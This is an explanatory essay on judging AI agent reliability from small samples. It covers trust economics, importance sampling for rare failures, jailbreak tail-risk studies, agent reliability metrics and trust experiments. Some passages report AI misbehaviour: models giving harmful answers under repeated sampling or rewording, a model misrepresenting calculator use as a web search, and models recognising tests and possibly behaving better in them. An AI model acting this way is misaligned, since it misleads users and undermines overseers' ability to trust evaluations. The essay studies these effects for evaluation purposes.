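Gans doesn't fit his model to data, so it can't be used to estimate how far real benchmarks mislead. Real tasks also don't lie along a line, and an invoice agent's decision is right or wrong rather than off by some amount. Gans shows that users are overexposed to large gaps in any number of dimensions, but the factor of two may not carry over. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes profiles and metrics of how uneven AI models are, which may provide some of the missing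 measurements.

### Finding out where a system works

A user who could see the expected error on each task before deciding whether to accept the system's answer would accept it only where the error was within her tolerance. Gans proves that such a user always gains something, however poor the system is on average, because some tasks lie close to a known point. The table applies his formulas to four cases, with gains measured relative to the value of a perfect answer.

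| Tolerance divided by average error | Gain per task, accepting everything | Gain per task, with a perfect signal | Most the signal is worth per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The last column compares the signal with the user's best alternative, which in the first row is to do without the system and in the last two is to accept every answer. The signal is worth most in the second row, where those two options are equally good and a user with the signal would accept about 62% of the answers. Gans applies the same reasoning to human review and concludes that review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to use without it.

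Most users have no such signal and have to learn by trial where the system works. Gans models a user who believes that similar tasks have similar reliability, and who always tests the system where she is least sure of it. After t tests, her greatest remaining uncertainty has an upper bound roughly proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most information that t tests could give her. Because γ grows with t, doubling the tests cuts the bound by less than half. γ grows faster when tasks differ in more ways or when reliability changes more abruptly between them. For one fairly rough pattern of reliability, halving the bound takes about four times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect, and about 64 times as many if they differ in five.

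Gans calls this a speed limit, but an upper bound on uncertainty guarantees a minimum rate of learning and doesn't rule out faster learning. Counting cases gives a simpler argument for slow learning. Suppose the invoice operator thinks that currency, format, supplier, size and type of goods could all affect the agent's performance, and she distinguishes three values of each. That makes 243 combinations, more than the 200 tasks she has checked. Unless she can use results from one combination to infer something about others, she can't yet know which combinations the agent handles correctly.

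A cautious user also learns only about the tasks she is willing to delegate. Suppose the operator handles foreign-currency invoices herself, and the vendor releases an update that makes the agent good at them. Her log covers only domestic invoices, so it contains no evidence of the improvement, and she keeps doing the foreign ones by hand. Gans calls this the abstention trap. He proves that if an improvement is too far from a user's experience for her to infer it, it has no effect on her results until she tries the system on those tasks, which she may never do.

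In the proof, Gans assumes that updates never make the system worse at anything, in order to show that lack of information alone is enough to create the trap. If updates can introduce faults, some of the operator's caution is justified. The trap is also weaker for tasks close to those she already delegates, because if the agent improves on the hardest tasks she delegates, she has reason to try it on slightly harder ones. She could escape the trap altogether by running the agent on some old foreign-currency invoices with known outcomes.

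### Bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a more general form of this problem. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they discover when a good first impression was wrong but not when a bad one was. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and novel options, even when the learner has no dislike of risk or novelty.

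A short trial can lead a company to drop good agents and keep poor ones. Suppose a company tries each new agent on five tasks and drops any that fails once. A good agent that fails on 5% of tasks passes with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, so the company drops it 23% of the time. A poor agent that fails on 15% of tasks passes 44% of the time.

Further checks can catch poor agents the company kept, but they can't recover good agents it dropped. If the company checks another 100 tasks from each agent that passed, and drops those with ten or more failures, it will catch about 94% of the remaining poor agents. It then keeps only about 2% of all poor agents but loses 25% of the good ones, nearly all of them in the first five tasks. The decision to drop them will look justified, since one failure in at most five tasks looks like a failure rate of 20% or more.

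The company could instead allow one failure in the first five tasks. It would then drop only 2% of good agents at that stage, but 84% of poor ones would pass. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in general, with slower adaptation protecting good options from early rejection but making people persist longer with bad ones.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect occurs even if users don't quit but only collect less evidence after a bad start. In his example, results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner sees two results, then ten more if the first two average above zero, but only one more if they don't. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero. In expectation, ten new results shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17, but a single new result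 only shrinks a first average of −1 to about −0.67. The bias disappears as the samples grow. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, are right on average from the start. But when the prior and the results are both normally distributed, more than half of them still end up with a belief below the true average across all cases.

Denrell also proves that the bias reverses if a good start leads to a smaller sample. In his example, swapping the two sample sizes would give an average of +0.14. The reversal matters for the invoice operator because, in the feedback loop that Lee and See describe, distrust leads people to stop using a system, while trust leads them to check it less. So the theory doesn't predict that users in general will trust a system too little or too much.

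### When another check is worth its cost

The simplest reason to check a result is to catch an error before it does harm. For this purpose, a check is worth the chance of an error multiplied by the loss the check would prevent. If a wrong payment costs the company $1,000 and the operator's checks catch every error, a check is worth up to 10 cents on a domestic invoice and up to $300 on a foreign-currency one at the failure rates above.

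A check may also be worth making for what the operator learns from it, but only if the result could change what she does later. Suppose each task the agent handles saves $10 and each failure costs $100. A good agent fails on 5% of tasks and gains the company an average of $5 per task, while a poor one fails on 15% and loses it $5. If a new agent is equally likely to be good or poor, the company gains nothing on average by adopting it without a trial.

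With 1,000 tasks to come, the strict five-task trial is worth about $825 before the cost of checking, and a 100-task trial with a cut-off of ten failures is worth about $2,290. The extra 95 checks therefore add about $15 each, so the longer trial is worthwhile if a check costs $5. With only 100 tasks to come, they add about $1.50 each, and at that price the company should stop after five. Early checks are the most useful in this respect because more tasks remain to benefit from what they reveal.

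Checks may become expensive relative to the work itself. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical paper on artificial general intelligence, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating tasks is falling faster than the cost of verifying the results, which widens the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. If the invoice agent became cheap enough to handle ten times as many invoices but each check took as long as before, an operator with the same amount of time for checking could check only a tenth of the previous share.

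### Learning from other users

Other users' results could give the operator more evidence without her having to check more tasks. If ten operators had each checked 200 similar tasks and found no failures, their combined 2,000 tasks would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5% to 0.15%. A colleague who had kept using the agent for foreign-currency invoices could also tell her that it had improved. But the hot stove effect can also bias shared evidence. In Denrell's example of online reviews, an unfairly bad rating will outlast an unfairly good one if people avoid badly reviewed products and only buyers write reviews.

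*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users over 100 rounds. In each round, every user solved a task alone, accepted an AI answer without checking it, or checked it. Users who checked learned how good the answer was, while those who accepted it unchecked got a weaker and overly favourable signal. Biswas scored overreliance by how often users accepted bad answers unchecked, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5.

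With an unreliable AI and hard tasks, letting users learn from each other's results made their levels of trust more alike but barely changed average overreliance, which stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whether the network was random or dominated by a few well-connected people. Sharing results gave each user a larger sample, which evened out individual luck. But all the results came from the same AI and the same mix of tasks, so sharing them couldn't remove an error that they had in common, such as the favourable signal from unchecked answers.

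When users passed on opinions instead of results, average trust at the end depended on how much the best-connected users trusted the system at the start. It was 0.55 if those users started out most trusting, 0.46 if they started out least trusting, and 0.53 if connections and initial trust were unrelated. When the best-connected users started out least trusting, overreliance also fell from 0.30 to 0.27.

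Seeing others skip checks had a much larger effect. Biswas made unchecked use more attractive to a user as more of their neighbours adopted it. Raising this social influence from zero to its highest setting cut the share of tasks that users checked from 29% to 0.2% and increased overreliance from 0.30 to 0.52. The habit spread even though a neighbour's decision not to check carries no new information about the AI's accuracy. The simulation can't show that real people copy each other like this, because Biswas built the copying in.

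Biswas also compared three remedies, at a level of social pull where users checked 4% of tasks. Cutting the cost of checking by three-quarters raised that share to 12%, weakening the social pull by 40% raised it to 17%, and making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%. However, Biswas set the pull of visible checking more than three times as strong as the pull of visible unchecked use, and at weaker settings the recovery was partial. The ranking of the remedies therefore depends partly on how strongly the simulation applied each one. Biswas did not fit the model to data, and presents the results as hypotheses for experiments with real users.

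If the invoice operator wants to learn from her colleagues, she should ask how many invoices of each type they have checked and how many errors they found. She would learn much less from hearing that they trust the agent or that they stopped checking it months ago.

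## Tests of AI systems that looked for rare failures

If ten operators have checked 2,000 invoices between them, there is only a 2% chance that they have seen a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. Researchers can test AI models on far more tasks than that and can choose tasks where they expect failures. Since 2025, several groups have done this with language models, the text-generating systems used in most current software agents.

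### Failures that cluster on a few inputs

A system that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million tasks, while one that is right 99.999% of the time ("five nines") fails 10 times. Both scores look close to perfect, but the first system fails 100 times as often. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculated that testers who pick inputs at random need ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

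Researchers took nine problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that current models solve almost perfectly, and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Then they collected 16 to 40 answers to each version from three small models. They counted a model as failing on a version if the majority vote over several of its answers was wrong.

In three cases, a single value of one variable accounted for most of the failures:

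- On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. The model kept converting the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.
- On a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.
- On a problem about fruit, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when an area was 35. The model got 35 × 43 wrong.

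Someone who tested gpt-oss-20b only on juggling problems without the fraction 2/7 would miss more than four-fifths of its failures, and could not tell from the results that the fraction was the cause.

These are extreme cases. On another problem, Gemini failed on 2.6% of versions, and its failures were much less concentrated. Voting also makes failures more concentrated, because it removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. A user who asks only once is exposed to both. Kim and colleagues had the resources to test only small models, so larger ones may have different patterns of failure.

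### How importance sampling works

Clusters make rare failures cheaper to measure. Testers can concentrate on inputs where failures are common and then correct for having done so, which statisticians call importance sampling. Take the failure rates assumed earlier for the invoice agent, 0.01% on domestic invoices and 30% on the foreign-currency ones that make up 1% of the work in spring. The operator could estimate the overall rate in four steps:

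1. She picks 200 old invoices, but makes 100 of them foreign-currency ones instead of the usual two.
2. She runs the agent on them and counts the failures. She should expect about 30, nearly all on foreign-currency invoices.
3. She gives each failure a weight, which is the share of that kind of invoice in real work divided by its share in the test. The weight is 1%/50%, or 0.02, for a foreign-currency invoice and 99%/50%, or 1.98, for a domestic one.
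4. She adds up the weights and divides by the number of tests. Thirty failures with a weight of 0.02 come to 0.6, and 0.6/200 is 0.3%, close to the true rate of 0.31%.

She would need about 2,500 randomly chosen invoices for an equally precise estimate. But a smaller test can match that precision only if it favours invoices the agent is more likely to get wrong. If she had filled half the test with large invoices, and size did not affect how often the agent failed, she would have gained no precision.

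Kim and colleagues found the weak spots with an automatic search called the cross-entropy method. It starts by picking all values equally often, then raises the chance of picking those that turned up in failures, and repeats this ten times. In the final test, they still drew 10% to 50% of inputs from the original range so that no input was ruled out.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem with votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, the saving almost disappeared, and most savings across the study were fivefold or less. Kim and colleagues calculated these savings in retrospect, from answers they had already collected for every input.

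The method distinguished models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their estimated failure rates ranged from 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.061% for Qwen. The search needed failures to learn from, so when a model never failed, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper limit on its failure rate, much like the 3/n bound.

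### Repeating and rewording a question

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can handle an input correctly once and fail on the same input later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. One question was how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, choosing the most probable word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

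An AI judge decided which answers were harmful. With so many answers per question, if it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would get at least one false alarm. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, but some of the rise may still come from its errors.

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, but they changed the model instead of the questions. They shifted its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial AI service don't have.

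They used this more efficient method to test how much wording matters. They had another model reword each question in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Safe answers to one phrasing are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer safely when the question is reworded, even if a person would consider the two phrasings equivalent.

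### Measures of agent reliability

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails consistently on the same tasks or intermittently on any task, and the two cause different problems. Suppose two agents both average 80%, but one always fails on the same 20% of tasks while the other has a 20% chance of failing on every task. An operator can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but she has to check everything the second one does.

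*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures to reveal such differences. Its measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, and the agent with random ones scores 0.36.

They grouped the measures into four dimensions, drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They tested the models on the 165 research and file-handling tasks in the GAIA benchmark and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark.

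| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, steps and costs | Models often failed to repeat a success. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most models coped with faulty tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording. |
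| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was | Newer models' confidence was closer to their success rates. On GAIA, it was not noticeably better at separating successes from failures. |
| Safety | Had an AI judge look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

The predictability result matters to anyone who wants to check only doubtful cases. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator decide which outputs to check.

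Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster. Across about two years of model releases, the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They conclude that reliability has lagged behind accuracy. The size of the lag depends on how they built the score, because two of its three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models and could rise only a little. The researchers also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

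Mistakes in the benchmark also affected the results. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' calibration scores as well as their accuracy. The 2026 conference version of the paper acknowledges that readers found a mistake in an earlier version's formula for outcome consistency.

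### Forecasting from small test sets

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions, but users then send it far more. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out that at this scale, events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from small tests in which none had occurred.

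A model that refuses a dangerous request still has some probability of complying on another run, which Jones and colleagues call the request's elicitation probability. If testers rank 1,000 requests by this probability, the tenth highest value is a rough estimate for the worst request in 100, and the highest is a rough estimate for the worst in 1,000. If the values near the top follow a regular pattern, testers can extend it to estimate the probability for the worst request in 100,000.

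The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Suppose that, of 1,000 test requests, the tenth-highest probability is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst in 100 to the worst in 1,000 has halved the exponent. Jones and colleagues assume that each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the worst request in 10,000 would succeed with probability 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 with probability 10⁻¹, or 10%. The developer would have good reason to worry about the model even though it had refused all 1,000 test requests. In general, Jones and colleagues assume that −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with log n, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n requests, and they fit that line to the ten highest values in the test.

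Researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses made little absolute difference. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

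The forecasts assume that the straight line continues beyond the test, that ten requests are enough to fit it, and that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. The invoice operator therefore couldn't rely on a forecast from spring invoices for December, when the invoices might be different. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the future requests from the same pool, and the larger set was at most a thousand times the size of the smaller one.

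In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer took too many samples. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate that broader probability, and used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and because the questions were split at random, rewordings of the same question could appear in both sets.

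*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to agents and trains them so that the forecasts become more accurate. It also objects to importance sampling because the method produces many failures on purpose, which is harmless when the failure is a wrong sum but could be dangerous when an agent can act on real systems.

### Choosing the range of inputs

A failure rate applies to a particular range of inputs, and targeted sampling can't define that range. Kim and colleagues could define theirs completely because each template had a fixed list of names and numbers, but nobody has such a list for everything people might type into a chatbot.

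Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for two rare failures, runaway answers and endless repetition, using prompts generated at random from the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model. Their method needs no access to the tested model's internals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens. From those they generated similar prompts whose answers were also at least 878 tokens long, and again kept the top tenth. After three such rounds, 33.5% of the prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about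 one such answer in the same number of runs.

The estimates depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. One model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, gave runaway answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but only 0.9% of prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. In other cases the estimate changed by up to a factor of about 100. Neither figure is more correct, because they describe different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their results do not estimate how often these failures occur in use. Their prompts were also unlike ordinary requests, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

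The failures that testers provoke may not look like the ones that occur naturally. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) collected a billion short answers from one small model, enough to obtain hundreds of natural examples of each rare behaviour, and compared these with examples from methods meant to produce the behaviour more often. Methods that needed little computation, such as adding an instruction, gave unrepresentative examples. Training on natural examples gave better ones but required about a million runs, which is much of the sampling that targeted methods are supposed to avoid. A developer who fixes the failures that a low-computation method produces may leave the common ones in place.

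### Behaviour under test and in use

Past use can supply a realistic range of inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then used an AI grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with it to see how accurate their forecasts were. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

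When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. In categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, because many rates had hardly changed.

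The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live product. When Williams and colleagues removed this source of error from the calculation, the largest error in any category was a factor of about 2.5. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour also changed more from week to week under one model than it did when the next model replaced it, though OpenAI was adjusting the product's instructions during this period.

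Simulation does little to reveal the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Realistic inputs also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

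This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it behaves differently in one. The reasoning it wrote while working gives more direct evidence. In tests designed to detect misbehaviour, the model wrote that it might be under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. An AI grader also judged that such thoughts had influenced the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues did not measure how much this changed the failure rate. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass any number of recognisable tests, which is the kind of clustering that Salako and Zhao warned about.

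In the simulated conversations, all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. Agents are harder to place in a realistic simulation because they act on systems outside the conversation. An operator who reruns old invoices through a new version of her agent can't let it pay them again, so she has to simulate the bank. Williams and colleagues faced the same problem with OpenAI's coding agent and used another model to simulate its tools' replies. When the simulating model had no extra information, a detector based on GPT-5.4 misidentified the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had the original code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. A more capable detector might still detect differences that GPT-5.4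 missed.

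## Experiments on how people judge a system from few observations

Statistical bounds and tests of AI models concern how much confidence a record justifies. Psychologists study how much confidence people take from a record by showing them one and observing what they do. Early experiments used lotteries and simulated factories, long before AI agents were available, and their results help explain newer findings.

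### Rare events in small samples

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each press showed one random outcome at no cost, and the students could press either button as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play.

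In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble appealed to 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who had sampled the outcomes. When the same amounts were gains, 48% of those who read the odds chose a 10% chance of 32 points over a sure 3, compared with 20% of those who had sampled. In both cases, the students who had sampled acted as if the 10% event were rarer than it was.

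The students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws per choice, or about seven from each button. A 10% event is absent from seven draws 48% of the time (0.9^7), so nearly half of the people who draw seven times see no sign that the gamble can go wrong. Another choice included a 2.5% event, which is absent from seven draws 84% of the time. Small samples don't make rare events look too rare on average, because someone who sees the event once in seven draws will estimate its frequency at 14%. But each person decides from their own sample, and if an event is rare enough, most samples don't contain it.

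Psychologists have argued about whether sampling error fully explains why people choose differently when they experience the odds than when they read them. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar (2006) reanalysed the data and concluded that it was enough to explain the choices. When they used the frequencies each student had seen, the choices fitted prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose when they know the odds. In that theory, people give small probabilities too much weight. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that sampling error was the largest cause of the gap, but some of the gap remained in studies that had almost eliminated sampling error.

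The answer affects what would help an operator. If Fox and Hadar are right, people's confidence fits their evidence reasonably well but the evidence is unrepresentative, so better-chosen observations should correct the problem. If people also underweight rare events that they have seen, an operator could have a representative record and still worry too little about the failures in it. The pooled data suggest that unrepresentative evidence is the larger problem.

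People stop surprisingly early, given that draws are free. Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac proposed in 2010 that small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes choosing easier. The invoice operator has more reason to stop early than the students had, because each observation takes her several minutes of checking.

### Trust in a simulated milk plant

Operators form attitudes towards the machines they use, whereas the students pressing buttons had no reason to form an attitude towards the buttons. The best-known experiments on how operators form these attitudes used a simulated pasteurising plant, where participants controlled a pump and a heater to process as much milk as possible. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius became finished product, cooler milk went round again and hotter milk went to waste. Participants could set the pump by hand or leave it in automatic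 mode, and in some sessions the experimenters made the pump or its display inaccurate.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports experiments in which trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even an error that had no effect on the plant's output. Otherwise, with a few exceptions, trust changed little with experience. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. Participants used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted.

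Later research has confirmed that bad results affect people's trust more than good ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists this as one of two main findings about how people adjust their trust, along with the finding that trust rises after successes and falls after failures. Failures of a fairly reliable system are in fact more informative than its successes. In the economic models, the good agent fails on 5% of tasks and the poor one on 15%, so a failure is three times as likely from the poor agent, while a success is only 1.12 times as likely from the good one. An operator who doesn't know which agent she has would need about ten successes to make up for a single failure. Experimenters who find a sharp drop in trust after a failure therefore have to compare it with the drop that the failure warrants before they can call it a bias.

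Jieun Lee repeated the pasteuriser experiment with 12 male students in Japan. She trained each of them for at least eight sessions, then gave them nine versions of the plant, in which the pump and the display could each be accurate, consistently wrong or randomly wrong. Three students let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant, so she analysed only the other nine students' results.

In this replication, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, whereas faith had come first in Muir and Moray's results. After the first use of the automatic pump, ratings of dependability explained 90% of the variation in overall trust, and ratings of faith explained 45%. At the end of training, the figures were 86% and 26%. With nine people, these percentages are very uncertain, and the wording of the questions may account for part of the difference. The dependability question was how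 far participants could count on the pump to do its job, which is almost the same as how far they trusted it. The faith question was whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future.

The second question is the one that matters to the invoice operator in December, but the students' overall trust followed their answers to it less closely. Asking her "How much do you trust the agent?" may show how well she thinks it is doing its present job, but little about how she expects it to handle unfamiliar invoices.

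The replication only partly reproduced the effect of incompetence. Random errors in the display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, but errors in the pump itself had no clear effect on overall trust. Interviews suggest this was because some students couldn't tell what was wrong. Lee thinks the errors may have been harder to notice because she ran the pump at a lower default rate than the one visible in a picture of the original plant. Her students also left the pump in automatic mode 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. She suggests that people had grown used to automation in the three decades between the experiments, though her students also came from a different culture and may have lacked confidence in controlling the pump by hand.

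### Missing failures when a system seems steady

Muir and Moray also found that participants with more trust in the automation monitored it less, as in the feedback loop that Lee and See describe.

In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured how often people miss an automated system's failures. They had 24 volunteers do three simulated flight tasks at once: steering, managing fuel and watching engine gauges. An automatic system handled most of the engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for half of the volunteers and switched between those levels every ten minutes for the other half.

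Volunteers with the changing system caught 82% of the faults that the automation missed, while those with the constant system caught only 33%. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency. In a second experiment, people whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly all the faults, even with constant automation. The volunteers with the constant system in the first experiment could evidently recognise faults, but they had two other tasks and no change in the automation to alert them, so they didn't look at the gauges often enough.

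Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that missed faults don't prove complacency. A busy person who looks at each instrument as often as it deserves will still miss some faults, so to show complacency, researchers would need to compare where people looked with the best possible schedule. The objection to the word "complacency" is fair, but missed faults affect the record in the same way whether or not the inattention was sensible.

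The invoice operator has other work to do, and a failure-free run is as steady as a record can be. If her attention slipped until she caught only a third of the agent's errors, the upper bound on its failure rate after 200 apparently clean tasks would be 4.5% rather than 1.5%. Her later checks may therefore be weaker evidence than her earlier ones, although they count equally in the log.

### Five conversations with an AI adviser

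Participants in the flight and pasteuriser experiments could see a failure if they looked in the right place. People who ask a language model for advice often can't, because they are asking about things they don't know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what people learn about a model's reliability under these conditions. (This is Cameron Jones, not the Jones who forecast rare failures from small tests.) Their experiments had the same basic plan:

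1. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated a confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and in the first two experiments participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.
2. The researchers chose four questions on which the participant had been very confident, two answered correctly and two wrongly. The participant discussed each with an AI adviser for up to five minutes. The adviser, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, had instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to make false statements. A "helpful" adviser argued for the correct answer all four times, and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer all four times.
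3. After each conversation the participant answered again. Participants in the feedback groups then saw the correct answer.
4. In a fifth conversation, the adviser argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

All 123 participants in the first experiment received feedback, and none of the 128 in the second did. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 participants to get feedback or not. About half of those 420 had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. All the participants in the three experiments were psychology students at one American university. The table shows how often participants followed the adviser in the fifth conversation.

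| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | After helpful advice | After unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One of the participant's least confident answers | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | One of the participant's least confident answers | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | The participant's most confident correct answer | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | The participant's most confident correct answer | No | 38% | 48% |

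Participants clearly distinguished good advisers from bad ones after only four conversations if they received feedback, but not otherwise. The gap between 38% and 48% is in the wrong direction but isn't statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, chance could easily shift it by 20 points either way, so the third experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from a helpful record. In the second experiment, nearly everyone followed the adviser, so a good record could hardly have raised that share further.

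In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, so the 67% of people with a helpful adviser who switched gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Yet their evidence favoured switching. Feedback had shown them that the adviser was right four times out of four, while they had been right only twice despite being very confident. By the rule of succession, four correct answers out of four give the next one a 5/6 chance (83%) of being correct. Their trust was reasonable, but it misled them because the experimenters had changed the adviser's behaviour after the fourth conversation.

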